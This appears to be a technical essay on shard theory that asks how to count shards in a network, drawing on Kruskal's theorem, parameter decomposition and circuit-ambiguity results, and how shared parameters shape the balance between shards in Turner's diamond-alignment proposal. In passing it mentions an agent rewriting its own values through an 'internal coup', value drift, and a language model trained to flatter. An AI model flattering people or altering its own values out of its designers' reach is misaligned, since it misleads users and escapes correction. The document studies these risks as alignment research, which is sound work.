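Dividing by action gives a donut shard and a friends shard. Dividing by eigenvector gives something more like a party shard, which favours both actions when either attraction is in view, and a second shard that favours the more prominent attraction. The division in the last row has a private shard for each goal and a common shard that serves both. All four divisions produce the same scores for every picture, so her behaviour is no reason to prefer one over another.

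There are infinitely many more ways to write W as a sum of terms. If W is the product of two matrices A and B, it is also the product of AR and R⁻¹B for any invertible matrix R, and each choice of R gives new terms. The number of terms has no upper limit either, since any term can be split in two.

The smallest possible number of terms is the rank of W, which is two here. Choosing the fewest terms settles the count but not which two terms are the shards. It also limits a layer with two features and two actions to at most two shards, whatever its history. But if sugar had produced the private donut term, praise the private friends term, and parties the common term, Pope and Turner's definition would arguably give three shards.

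Ablation can confirm whichever division a researcher starts with, so it doesn't settle how many shards the network has. Removing the donut term from the division by action leaves (0, 0; 1, 2), while removing the private donut term leaves (1, 1; 1, 2). Each removal has exactly the effect that its own division predicts.

### What contexts can add

Unlike the candidate shards so far, which have fixed strengths, real shards depend on context. Suppose W really consists of the two terms in the division by action, and a meal halves the donut term. The meal then changes W from (2, 1; 1, 2) to (1, 0.5; 1, 2). Rescaling the eigenvector terms can't produce the second matrix, because any combination of them has equal top-left and bottom-right entries. Rescaling the terms in the division by feature can't produce it either.

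In general, shard r takes a combination of features bᵣ as input and adds a pattern aᵣ to the scores, with a strength cᵣ that varies by context. The weight from feature j to action i in context k is the sum over all shards of aᵢᵣ × bⱼᵣ × cₖᵣ. These weights form a three-way array, or tensor, and the problem is to recover each shard's term from it.

Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977 that the answer is unique under certain conditions. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, contrasts this with matrices, where sums of two or more rank-one terms are never unique. The condition uses the Kruskal rank of a list of vectors, which is the largest number j such that every set of j vectors from the list is linearly independent. For r terms, the Kruskal ranks of the three lists must satisfy

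k(a) + k(b) + k(c) ≥ 2r + 2.

The terms are then unique, except for their order and for scale factors that can move between the parts of a term. With two shards, the three ranks must add up to at least 6. None can exceed 2, so each must equal 2, which means the two vectors in each list must not be proportional to each other.

| | Donut shard | Friends shard | Kruskal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern added to the scores | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
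| Features read | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 2 |
| Strength before and after the meal | (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 2 |

The example only just meets the condition. To find the shards, a researcher can multiply the second matrix by the inverse of the first, which gives (0.5, 0; 0, 1). Its eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are the patterns the shards add to the scores. Its eigenvalues, 0.5 and 1, show that the meal halved one shard and left the other unchanged.

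If the meal had halved both shards, their strengths would have been proportional and the ranks would have added up to only 5. According to *Kruskal's theorem* (2009), uniqueness requires every Kruskal rank to be at least 2, so the shards could not have been identified uniquely in this case. A second context helps only if it changes the shards' strengths in different proportions.

If two shards always rise and fall together, the guarantee can fail for a much larger set. With 20 shards, the ranks could then add up to at most 20 + 20 + 1 = 41, one short of the required 42. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) relaxes the condition, but a set with such a pair fails the relaxed version too. However, a lemma in Rhodes's proof implies that if all 20 patterns are linearly independent, and so are all 20 readings, the other 18 shards can still be recovered one by one,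 and only the pair stays merged in a block.

The calculation can give a unique answer and still miscount the shards. Suppose W consists of the two private terms and the common term, and the meal halves only the private donut term. The matrix after the meal is (1.5, 1; 1, 2). The same calculation finds two terms: (1.5, 0; 0, 0), which falls to two thirds of its strength after the meal, and (0.5, 1; 1, 2), which doesn't change. These terms satisfy Kruskal's condition, so no other pair fits both contexts, yet the network has three shards by construction. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) states the theorem in a form that shows r is the smallest possible number of terms, but this doesn't establish that the network uses the smallest number.

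More contexts wouldn't make the three shards identifiable. Identifying three terms requires ranks that add up to at least 8, but two features and two actions allow at most 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. A third feature would make 8 possible.

This use of Kruskal's theorem is only an illustration. It assumes that the shards' effects add up and that a context multiplies each shard by a single number. These assumptions may not hold in a network with several nonlinear layers. The theorem does show that researchers should vary the contexts they test. Testing a donut-eater who is hungry at some parties and full at others will reveal more than testing her at many similar parties.

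### How many explanations fit one small network

Nonlinear steps might leave less freedom than a single matrix does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and was trained to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true.

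Researchers listed the possible circuits in a network and ran each one with everything else removed. They found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each of these circuits' neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for the task. One checks that at least one input is true and that not both are. The other checks whether only the first is true or only the second. The researchers found 159 ways to match the steps of these algorithms to groups of neurons such that intervening on a step always had the same effect as intervening on its neurons. These included matches for both algorithms, so even this strict causal test did not show which one the network used.

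The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

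The 85 circuits are overlapping accounts of one behaviour, not 85 shards. This is a reason not to count shards by counting the circuits that can produce a behaviour. The result depends on a lenient standard, since a circuit passed if it worked alone, even if the removed parts normally contributed to the answer. The researchers suggest requiring a causal justification for leaving parts out.

In another, more encouraging experiment, they trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, and did not change significantly after that. A network with many tasks seems to allow fewer explanations of how it does each one, so an agent with many motives might be easier to divide into shards than a network with a single task. But the problem remained in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from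 ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may accept any explanation that lets them do so, even if others work as well. That is reasonable for steering a motive, but it doesn't support a claim that a network has three shards if an equally good explanation has two.

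### Splitting up the parameters

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to choose between such explanations by adding requirements. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) looked for components that are as simple as possible and add up to the network's parameters, with as few as possible needed for any one input. A component is simpler if it has lower rank and occupies fewer layers. Together these requirements favour a short description of what the network does on each input.

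A component has a value for every weight in the network, so several components can use the same weight. In the division of W into private and common parts, the top-left weight of 2 is the sum of 1 from the private donut term and 1 from the common term. Braun and colleagues suggest that a fact such as "the sky is blue" could be one component even if it is spread over many neurons and layers. Removing the component should then make no difference on inputs that don't involve the fact.

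Requiring the network to use few components per input can favor one division of W over another, but which one depends on the inputs. The table shows how many terms the network needs to get the scores right.

| How to divide W | Only a donut in view | Donut and friends equally prominent |
|---|---|---|
| By action | 2 | 2 |
| By feature | 1 | 2 |
| By eigenvector | 2 | 1 |
| Into private and common parts | 2 | 3 |

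The division by feature is best if the donut-eater usually sees one attraction at a time. If donuts and friends always appear together in equal amounts, the division by eigenvector is best, and one of its two terms has no effect. The same four weights can therefore contain two active shards or one, depending on the situations she encounters.

Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, which estimates how much each component contributes to the output, keeps only the top few, and trains those to reproduce the output without the rest. They tested it on the network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs that Bhagat and colleagues later re-examined. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions, even though the functions shared neurons.

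The method takes a lot of compute because each component is as large as the whole network. It also requires choosing the number of components in advance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces the large components with rank-one pieces of single weight matrices, called subcomponents. A second network predicts how important each subcomponent is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training weakens the subcomponents at random, allowing larger reductions for the less important ones, and adjusts them so that the output stays the same. It also penalises high importance, so a subcomponent should score highly only if the network needs it to produce that output.

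The two methods gave different results for the 50-neuron network. Both divided the weights leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. For the weights leading out, the earlier method found about 100 components, while the later one found 50 subcomponents that were all active together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpreted as a single component of rank 50. They think the earlier count was wrong because of a poor choice of how many components to keep. But their own method also split the outgoing weights into about 100 parts when they set the penalty on importance too high. The count for the outgoing weights was therefore 1, 50 or about 100, depending on the method, its settings, and whether components or subcomponents were counted.

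### Ten thousand pieces of a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach from toy networks to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its version searches for the most damaging combination of removals instead of relying only on random ones. Without a test of this kind, a decomposition could consist of made-up components, one for each training example, that each reproduced the right output for that example alone. Such a decomposition fails if the output has to stay the same whichever unimportant components are present, because the made-up components would interfere with one another.

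The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents available to it. The model needed an average of 205 of them for each word or word fragment it read. In the attention layer the researchers examined most closely, the subcomponents were usually spread over several heads, so the number of heads would not have given the number of these computations.

The number of subcomponents in use also seems to reflect more than just how many are available. The researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, by a slightly different criterion for being in use. By contrast, the number of entries used by dictionaries trained on the same model's activations grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

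However, the pieces can differ between runs even when their number is stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the average similarity between each subcomponent and its best match in another run was only 0.28, where 1 would mean identical. Before training it was about 0.01, so the runs had something in common. They doubt that there is a single correct set, and suggest that there may be a range of equally good ones. Likewise, the smallest number of terms for W is always two, but the terms can vary.

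The decomposition is also incomplete. When subcomponents were removed at random, the rest predicted text about as well as the original model had after 27 per cent of its training. A long enough search still found sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal drastically changed the output. Some of this sensitivity is expected if circuits share neurons, because an adversary could remove only the inactive circuits whose noise pushes in one direction. An unlimited adversary would make every circuit seem important on every input. The number of components counted as in use therefore depends partly on how hard the researchers search for exceptions.

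Shared neurons can also make the count too low. In Gibson's ping-pong design, 64 circuits can fit into layers of 21 neurons, with groups of eight that share either their input neurons or their output neurons. The eight circuits in a group still sum to a rank-one matrix, so a method that only limits rank could find eight components instead of 64. Bushnaq and colleagues discourage such mergers by penalizing one subcomponent that is important half the time slightly more than a pair that are each important a quarter of the time. They acknowledge having no general measure of how simple a component is, and that other failures of this kind may remain.

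These subcomponents are much smaller than shards. For example, one responds to forms of the verb "to be", and another to words such as "and" and "or". The model learned only to predict text, so no reward grouped them into shards. Even a perfect list of subcomponents would not show which ones belong to the same shard.

### Shards as patterns in training updates

One proposal uses the training history to determine how many shards a network has. It was meant to define "shard" in a way that could be implemented in code, and it includes some admittedly arbitrary choices for that purpose. It identifies contextually activated computations with directions in parameter space, and it replaces "similar reinforcement events" with similar parameter updates during reinforcement learning.

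A reward at a party may strengthen several motives, so an update should be able to belong to several groups. The proposal is therefore to train a sparse autoencoder on the updates, which turns each update into a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. Each direction is then a shard, and the updates that use it are the similar reinforcement events that built it. In principle, this gives each shard both a common origin and a definite place in the network, and the number of shards is the number of dictionary directions that the updates use.

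The practical obstacle is the size of the updates. An activation vector usually has a few thousand numbers, but an update has one for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, one update takes up 16 gigabytes and 10,000 updates take up 160 terabytes. A dictionary of 10,000 directions would contain 80 trillion numbers.

The proposal suggests studying only some of the parameters, or training the autoencoder alongside the model and keeping only the latest updates. It also suggests storing the dictionary in a compressed, low-rank form, as Local Loss Landscape Decomposition does. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes that method as searching for directions that reconstruct the gradients of individual examples instead of the weights.

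It may also be impossible to rebuild an update from a reasonably small number of directions, such as 100. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning leaves most parameters almost unchanged, which the proposal treats as somewhat encouraging. But the autoencoder works only if updates are combinations of a few recurring patterns, and the number of parameters that change doesn't establish this. Updates that each change only a few parameters could have no patterns in common, and updates that change every parameter could be combinations of just two patterns.

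Even if the method worked, its directions might not match what people mean by shards. An update usually averages over many episodes, so motives that earn reward in the same batches could end up in one direction. Updates also record only changes to the network, so they leave out computations it already had. If a language model learned to flatter people from predicting text, and reward only made it flatter more often, the direction might contain that small adjustment and miss most of the computation behind the flattery. The number of shards could also depend on the size of the dictionary, which researchers choose. If a larger dictionary splits "food" into "donuts" and "juice", as dictionaries of activations often do, the definition gives no way to decide which count is right.

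Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a related approach that might help provide the missing tools. They would decompose the model's parameters into subcomponents, then describe each update as strengthening, weakening or altering existing subcomponents, or adding new ones. Researchers could then group the subcomponents that the same rewards strengthened and see which ones belong to several groups.

### Counting at a chosen grain

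Another response is to accept that the number of shards depends on how finely one divides the network, and to report the level of division along with the count. Shi and colleagues do something similar for features. They fix the type of decoder, the distribution of the features and the allowed error before measuring how many features per dimension a layer holds.

The language-model work includes an explicit setting for how finely the network is divided. Bushnaq and colleagues combine subcomponents into larger components by minimising the sum of two penalties, which apply each time a component is needed. The first is for specifying which component it is, and the second grows with the number of subcomponents inside it. A number called α sets the weight of the second penalty. Merging makes components easier to list but more complicated to inspect, so raising α favours a larger number of smaller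 components.

Merging two subcomponents that are needed equally often reduces the cost when α is less than p/(1 − p) × ½ log₂ k, where p is the chance that one is needed when the other is, and k is the number of components. The table shows this rule applied to 10,000 components.

| Chance that one is needed when the other is | Count them as one if α is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.6 |
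| 90% | 60 |

At α = 5, a hunger subcomponent and an approval subcomponent would form one component if the donut-eater spent half her hungry hours at parties, and two if she spent a tenth of them there. The researchers did not tune α carefully because they found the subcomponents easy enough to interpret without merging them. Anyone counting shards would have to choose a value for α, and the best value may depend on the purpose. Removing one motive requires a finer division than roughly describing the agent.

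Someone working on shard theory in its early days went further and dropped the idea of a definite list. The argument starts with a three-layer language model trained by reinforcement learning. One can describe it as a single agent or as three agents that pass messages to one another, and the training process is the same either way. Suppose that training rewards manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people, that each layer specialises in one of these, and that each reward changes only the layer responsible. The layers would then acquire different values, and the model's behaviour would be a compromise among them.

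Real specialisation is much less strict, and credit assignment is noisy. According to this argument, a trained system therefore contains something like a continuous distribution of possible internal agents, and shards are the dense regions of that distribution. If so, no single version of a value is the "true" one.

This picture fits the evidence of partial overlap better than a list of separate modules does. But it doesn't define the space the agents are distributed in or how to measure density there, and the number of dense regions depends on how much the data are smoothed. Two bell curves of equal height and width add up to a curve with two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Any smoothing widens the curves and can turn two peaks into one. Shards might be like dense regions, but without a rule for smoothing, that description doesn't determine how many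 there are.

In some cases, there may also be no choice of grain that gives a satisfactory whole number. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue this about conscious subjects in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole*. They imagine an AI system in orbit that controls 200 robots, each with its own processor. With enough connections it is plausibly one subject, and with very few it is plausibly 201. If someone adds the connections one at a time, no single addition seems likely to take the number from 201 to 1. They compare the cases in between to a complicated cloudscape, which a map of its shapes would describe better than a count of clouds.

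Shards needn't be conscious, so the argument applies to them only by analogy. But it may be easier to accept for shards. The main objection Schwitzgebel and Nelson have to answer is that nobody can imagine being part of a subject. Two motives can be partly separate without either being conscious, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

They suggest that experience A might be unified with B, and B with C, without A being unified with C. Motives could be related in the same way. Suppose that weakening either hunger or approval by a fixed amount changes pleasure by 30 per cent, while hunger and approval change each other by only 5 per cent. A researcher who counts two motives as distinct when the side effect is below 20 per cent will find hunger and approval distinct from each other but not from pleasure. No count of shards fits this result, because counting one would join hunger and approval,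 which passed her test, and counting two or three would separate a pair that failed it. She could change the threshold until a count fits, but she would learn more about the network from a table of the side effects.

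## How sharing affects the balance between shards

If two shards share part of a network, it isn't obvious which shard's strength that part adds to, or whether training can strengthen one shard without changing the other. This matters because much of the shard literature assumes that some shards can be called strong and others weak, which might be possible even without an agreed count of the shards. The literature describes shards that bid for plans, form coalitions and negotiate, and it includes a proposal to align an AI system by giving one wanted shard enough influence, without removing the others.

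### Bids, coalitions and handshakes

In the Alignment Forum's entry on shard theory, Udell and Noosphere89 write that the shards of a large network can be sophisticated enough to be modelled as players in negotiation games. They suggest that this might explain akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement) and how moral reflection changes people's values. In other descriptions of the theory, shards can also form coalitions. Shards that cooperate can use each other's strategies, and they can keep a rival weak by avoiding situations that would activate it, since an inactive shard gets no reinforcement.

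Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, applied this picture to a designer who wants an AI system that makes a lot of diamonds. Diamonds stand in for human values, which are much more complicated. In Turner's story, a network first learns to predict data and imitate people. It then earns reward for approaching diamonds, and later for completing tasks that each end near a diamond, such as solving mazes and winning at chess. Besides a diamond shard, it acquires shards for power, games, reward and human approval. Turner accepts these other shards because the aim is only to make the diamond shard powerful. The diamond shard should be strengthened the most, since every reward involves a diamond.

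Later the agent learns to model its own shards and finds that they interfere with each other. A subshard for seeing diamonds might make it go to look at one nearby and miss a chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. Acquiring the 100 first would be better for both this subshard and the one for acquiring diamonds, so the agent modifies itself to act that way. Turner calls such a settlement a values handshake. In the discussion that followed, one proponent guessed that a shard's share in the settlement would be roughly proportional to its strength, above some minimum. Turner's story also allows for an "internal coup", in which some shards suddenly push for a self-modification that changes the balance.

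Some readers doubt that shards bargain. One doubted that sophisticated game theory happens between shards in the brain, and that an AI system would preserve its values through coalitions. The system might instead have a single planning shard, or many that merge into one. *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* tentatively suggests that a coalition in a neural network might form when the early part of one shard's circuit also activates another shard's circuit, so that the two become active together and perhaps eventually merge. If so, a coalition is a form of sharing, and a strong coalition would be hard to distinguish from a single shard.

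As a critical summary pointed out in December 2022, shard theory doesn't specify what form shards' bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action. A claim about the balance between shards therefore needs a definition of strength from outside the theory.

A claim about the balance between shards also needs to specify which kind of balance is meant. A designer who wants a powerful diamond shard may mean one that contributes a lot to the agent's present decisions. Shard theorists also discuss value drift, which they define as reinforcement substantially changing the balance of power among the shards that are active in everyday situations. Sharing causes different problems for each idea.

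### Dividing the credit for one decision

Suppose hunger (shard A) and expected pleasure (shard B) both make the donut-eater more likely to walk to the donut. A part of the network that both shards use adds 4 to the score for walking. A part that only A uses adds 2, and a part that only B uses adds 1, so the total is 7. The table shows three ways to measure the shards' strengths.

| Measure | A | B | Sum | Question it answers |
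|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything the shard uses | 6 | 5 | 11 | How much does the score depend on the shard's parts? |
| Shapley division | 4 | 3 | 7 | How can the shards divide the credit for the whole score? |
| Remove only the private part | 2 | 1 | 3 | How much does the shard add if the other keeps the shared part? |

The figures in the first row add up to more than the total because both include the shared part. They are still correct answers to the question in the last column. They also give each shard's contribution when only that shard is active, if either shard can activate the shared part.

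The Shapley division comes from cooperative game theory. It averages what each shard adds over every possible order of adding them. If A comes first, it adds 6, and B then adds 1. If B comes first, it adds 5, and A then adds 2. The averages are 4 for A and 3 for B, which add up to 7 because the method gives each shard half of the shared part. This is a convention for dividing credit, and no experiment on the network could show that half of the shared part belongs to A.

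A is stronger than B by every measure. With two shards and one shared part, the choice of measure never changes which shard is stronger, because the shared part adds the same amount to both. But it does change the size of the difference. A is 20 per cent stronger by the first measure and twice as strong by the last. If a handshake divided the future in proportion to strength, A would get 55, 57 or 67 per cent of it, depending on the measure.

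With a third shard, the order of the shards by strength can also depend on how we count shared parts. Suppose shard C adds 3 through parts of its own. B is stronger than C if we count everything B uses (5 against 3), equally strong if we use the Shapley division (3 each), and weaker if we count only private parts (1 against 3).

The Shapley division also depends on how many shards the observer counts. Suppose the observer counts B as two shards, each of which uses the shared part and has a private part worth 0.5. The shared part is then split three ways. A gets 3.33 and B's two shards get 3.67 in total, so B now gets more than A, although the network hasn't changed.

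These examples assume that contributions add up, which is plausible for the scores that a network converts into probabilities. *Logits log odds and loss for parallel circuits* argues that networks add these scores, called logits, to combine roughly independent information from parallel circuits. Probabilities don't add in the same way. If staying put has a score of 0 and walking has a score of 7, the donut-eater walks 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing everything A uses lowers this to 73 per cent, and removing everything B uses lowers it to 88 per cent. A is more than twice as strong as B when measured by the fall in probability, but only 20 per cent stronger when measured by the fall in score.

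The right measure also depends on what the shards compete with. Suppose B favours a sofa across the room instead of the donut, and the shared part is a readiness to get up, which adds 4 to both scores. The table shows the resulting probabilities.

| | Donut | Sofa | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part active (scores 6, 5, 0) | 73.0% | 26.8% | 0.2% |
| Shared part silenced (scores 2, 1, 0) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

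In both rows, the donut-eater is 2.7 times as likely to choose the donut as the sofa. Each shard's private part determines this ratio, while the shared part mostly affects whether she gets up at all. In this example, comparing the private parts is therefore enough to tell which shard is more likely to win a conflict, but predicting whether she will move also requires counting the shared part.

This matters less when influences share little computation. In the maze-solving mouse, for instance, the cheese and top-right vectors have roughly additive effects. If that additivity held up in stricter tests, the mouse's two motives would be easier to compare.

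### What one training step does to both shards

Training raises a different problem because it changes parameters that several shards may use. Let f_A and f_B be the influences of shards A and B on the score. The gradient ∇f_A gives the rate at which f_A changes with each parameter. To strengthen A, a training step adds η∇f_A to the parameters, where η is the learning rate.

If the step is small, the change in B is the sum, over all the parameters, of how far each one moved times how sensitive B is to it:

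change in f_B ≈ η ∇f_A · ∇f_B.

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. Only parameters that affect both shards contribute to it.

Suppose a shared weight s carries the signal that a donut is near, and each shard multiplies this signal by its own weight, so f_A = s·a and f_B = s·b. Let s = 1, a = 2 and b = 1. In the order s, a, b, the gradient of A is (2, 1, 0) and the gradient of B is (1, 0, 1). Their inner product is 2, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the formula predicts that a step along A's gradient will raise B by 0.2.

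The step raises s to 1.2 and a to 2.1, and leaves B's own weight, b, at 1. A's influence rises from 2 to 1.2 × 2.1 = 2.52, and B's rises from 1 to 1.2 × 1 = 1.2. The step was meant to strengthen only A, but it also made B 20 per cent stronger.

The effect on the balance again depends on how we measure it. The ratio of A's influence to B's rises from 2 to 2.1, as it would have if s had stayed fixed, because s multiplies both influences and cancels out. But the difference between them grows from 1 to 1.32, compared with 1.1 with s fixed. If A and B favour different actions, the probability of A's action rises from 73 to 79 per cent, compared with 75 per cent with s fixed. A third shard that doesn't use s would become weaker relative to both.

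Usually, though, a reward strengthens the action the agent took and every active influence that favoured it. If A and B both favoured it, the step follows the gradient of their sum, which is (3, 1, 1). A rises to 2.73 and B to 1.43. A gains more, but the ratio of A to B falls from 2 to 1.91. If training continued this way, a and b would keep growing by equal amounts, so the ratio would approach 1 while the gap between A and B kept widening.

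This result is relevant to Turner's expectation that training will strengthen the diamond shard most. In a comment on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, one reader noted that Turner's story seems to require training to develop the successful shard instead of promoting every relevant one. The reader saw no reason why a single training step would do this, since it strengthens all the inputs to a neuron that would have contributed to the desired result. In the example, B does grow, as the reader expected, but A grows more, which fits Turner's expectation. Turner could add that the approval shard was inactive or irrelevant at most of the rewards, so its private weights would rarely have changed. It would still have gained from any parts it shared with the diamond shard.

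The reader also suggested that a lead might build up over many steps, as a shard that works well comes to use more of the network, including parts taken from less successful shards. The example gives a hint of this. A step aimed at A raises A by 0.52, but a step aimed at B raises B by only 0.21, because A is more sensitive to the shared weight. However, B keeps its share of s in either case, so this doesn't show that a leading shard would deprive the others of the parts they use.

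### When shared neurons don't couple shards

Two shards can also share every neuron and every weight in a layer without affecting each other much. Suppose hunger and pleasure act through the same two neurons, whose weights to the walking score are 3 and 1. Hunger sets the neurons' activations to (1, 1), so it contributes 3 + 1 = 4. Pleasure sets them to (1, −0.9), so it contributes 3 − 0.9 = 2.1.

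The gradient of each contribution with respect to the two weights is its pattern of activations. The inner product of the two gradients is therefore 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so they are nearly perpendicular. A step that strengthens hunger at a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to 3.1 and 1.1. Hunger's contribution rises from 4 to 4.2, but pleasure's rises only from 2.1 to 2.11, because the increase in the second weight lowers it almost as much as the increase in the first raises it.

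More generally, the inner product of two shards' gradients for one layer's weights is the product of two overlaps. The first is between the activations that enter the layer when each shard is active, and the second is between the signals that training sends back through the layer for each shard. If these overlaps have cosines of 0.3 and 0.9, the gradients have a cosine of 0.27. Two motives that lead to the same movements may therefore be only weakly coupled in a layer if different situations activate them.

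The coupling for the whole network is the sum over its layers, so measuring one layer isn't enough. Fabien Roger compares shard theory to a design like that of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, in which one part of the network encodes the situation and another estimates its value from that encoding. Reward trains both parts. If many shards replaced the part that estimates value, each reward could still change the encoding they all use.

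The inner product can also be negative. If a shared part supports A and opposes B, strengthening A through it weakens B. Even if the product is zero, the shards may not stay independent, because gradients change during training. Most training software also rescales the step for each parameter, so training one shard can change the other even when their gradients are perpendicular.

Emergent misalignment shows that coupling can be strong, and gradient routing shows that training can reduce it, but neither shows how strongly an ordinary agent's shards are coupled. Researchers could test this directly by computing the gradients of two measured influences on many inputs, using the formula to predict how a small step on one would change the other, and then taking the step to check the prediction.

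### Why sharing can make rebalancing slow

A footnote in Turner's diamond proposal refers to the neural tangent kernel, which is a table of the inner products between gradients for every pair of outputs. For the network with the weights s, a and b, the kernel is:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 |

Each row shows how much a unit of training pressure on A or on B changes the shard in that row, before multiplying by the learning rate. If training pushes A and B up in the ratio 2 to 1, both rise in that ratio, by 6 times the pressure applied. If it pushes A up and B down in the ratio 1 to 2, the kernel multiplies the pressure by only 1. The same amount of pressure therefore changes the shards six times as much when it strengthens the existing mixture as when it trades one shard off against the other.

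This happens because the two pressures on the shared weight s cancel. One unit of upward pressure on A pushes s up by 2, and two units of downward pressure on B push it down by 2. Only the private weights change, so at a learning rate of 0.1, A rises from 2 to 2.1 and B falls from 1 to 0.8. If each shard had its own copy of s, the same pressures would raise A to 2.52 and lower B to 0.64.

Turner adds in a footnote that the kernel seems to adapt to the task, so a network learns faster along dimensions similar to those it has already acquired. *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* mentions a related intuition, that reinforcement learning on a language model mostly boosts or suppresses a few circuits it already has. If both are right, it matters a great deal whether a reward boosts a circuit that only the wanted shard uses or one that many shards use.

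A designer who knows about both shards and can measure them can avoid this problem by subtracting from A's gradient the part that lies along B's. This leaves (1, 1, −1). A step of 0.1 in this direction raises s to 1.1 and a to 2.1 but lowers b to 0.9. A rises from 2 to 2.31, less than it would have from the ordinary step, while B barely changes, from 1 to 0.99. This works unless the two gradients are parallel, as they would be if s were the only weight that could change. The designer also has to measure the effects of each later step.

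### Shards as parties to a bargain

Bargaining requires more than strength. *Part 6* of a game theory series based on a textbook by Martin Osborne describes the simplest case, in which two players divide a surplus. Each has a disagreement payoff, the amount it can guarantee itself outside the negotiation.

If A and B were dividing their total of 7, their disagreement payoffs would depend on what happened to the shared part if they failed to agree. If each could count on keeping it, A would be sure of 6 and B of 5, and they could not agree because no division of 7 gives both that much. If neither kept it, they would be sure of 2 and 1, and splitting the remaining 4 equally would give them 4 and 3, the same as the Shapley division. If only A kept it, A would be sure of 6 and B of 1, which leaves nothing to negotiate over.

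Nothing in the network selects one of these cases. A can't withhold the shared part from B without losing it too. A shard might still have other leverage, such as steering the agent away from situations that activate its rival. But anyone who claims that two shards have struck a bargain should specify what each could do without the other, and sharing often makes this unclear.

Some handshakes avoid the difficulty. When Turner's agent acquires the 100 diamonds before it looks at the nearby one, both subshards get more of what they favour, so the result is an improvement however one measures their strengths, even though they use the same concept of a diamond. The difficulty returns when one shard can gain only at the other's expense, because the settlement depends on their relative strength.

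Sharing also makes it harder for shards to hide plans from one another. In one example from the shard literature, Alice, an atheist, is dating Rick, who is religious. Her shards for making Rick happy and winning his approval favour converting, but her other shards would oppose an open plan to convert. So she finds innocent reasons to go to church with him, such as that it is respectful or interesting, and eventually converts. A reader objected that if all her shards use the same world model, the ones that oppose conversion should foresee that going to church will lead to it. Another thought that shards can't hide anything from one another because they aren't physically or logically distinct.

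The example's author replied, with some uncertainty, that part of planning may be subconscious, so some shards may not have access to every question put to the world model. Shards could then keep secrets from each other despite sharing the model, but only if they use it somewhat separately, and we can't tell from Alice's behaviour alone whether they do.

The idea that a designer can remove or strengthen shards one at a time, as if they were separate parties, needs the most revision. Removing everything A uses would leave B with an influence of 1, compared with 5 when B acts alone with the shared part intact. Limiting the shared part's activations would hold both shards back. In Turner's story, the agent might limit how strongly its own shards can activate, and it would face the same problem. To change one shard alone, a designer or an agent has to find the parts that only that shard uses,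 or a direction of change that leaves the other shard's influence the same.

### How much a wanted shard can protect

One argument for tolerating a mixture of shards is that with more shards influencing decisions, it is more likely that some of them are what the designer wanted. The size of this benefit depends on whether the shards can go wrong independently. If each of ten shards has an independent 10 per cent chance of being suitable, the chance that at least one is suitable is 65 per cent. If all ten rely on the same learned concept, and their suitability depends on whether that concept is right, the chance is still 10 per cent.

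A critic of the diamond proposal argued that a mixture of shards needn't produce a mixture of behaviour, because a highly correlated group with enough of the weight can determine what the agent does. Shared parts of the network are one source of such correlations. Ten weak shards that are all activated by the same signal may together outweigh a wanted shard that is stronger than any one of them.

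*Value drift threat models* imagines an agent with a thousand shards, one of which matches human values exactly, and argues that this isn't enough to make the agent safe. Training shaped all the shards to work together to optimise some measure of performance, so the matching shard can't be judged in isolation. For example, it may act through plans and habits that mainly serve the other 999.

Such arguments show that a shard's power has to be defined by what it can do against particular rivals in particular situations, not that a wanted shard is useless. Researchers could test whether an agent still chooses diamonds over power after a specified intervention doubles the private influence of its power-seeking shard. They could also test whether a particular round of training strengthens diamond-seeking without strengthening power-seeking. Neither test requires deciding which shard the shared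 parts belong to. By contrast, a claim that the diamond shard has 60 per cent of the influence means little until someone specifies the measure, the list of shards and the range of situations.
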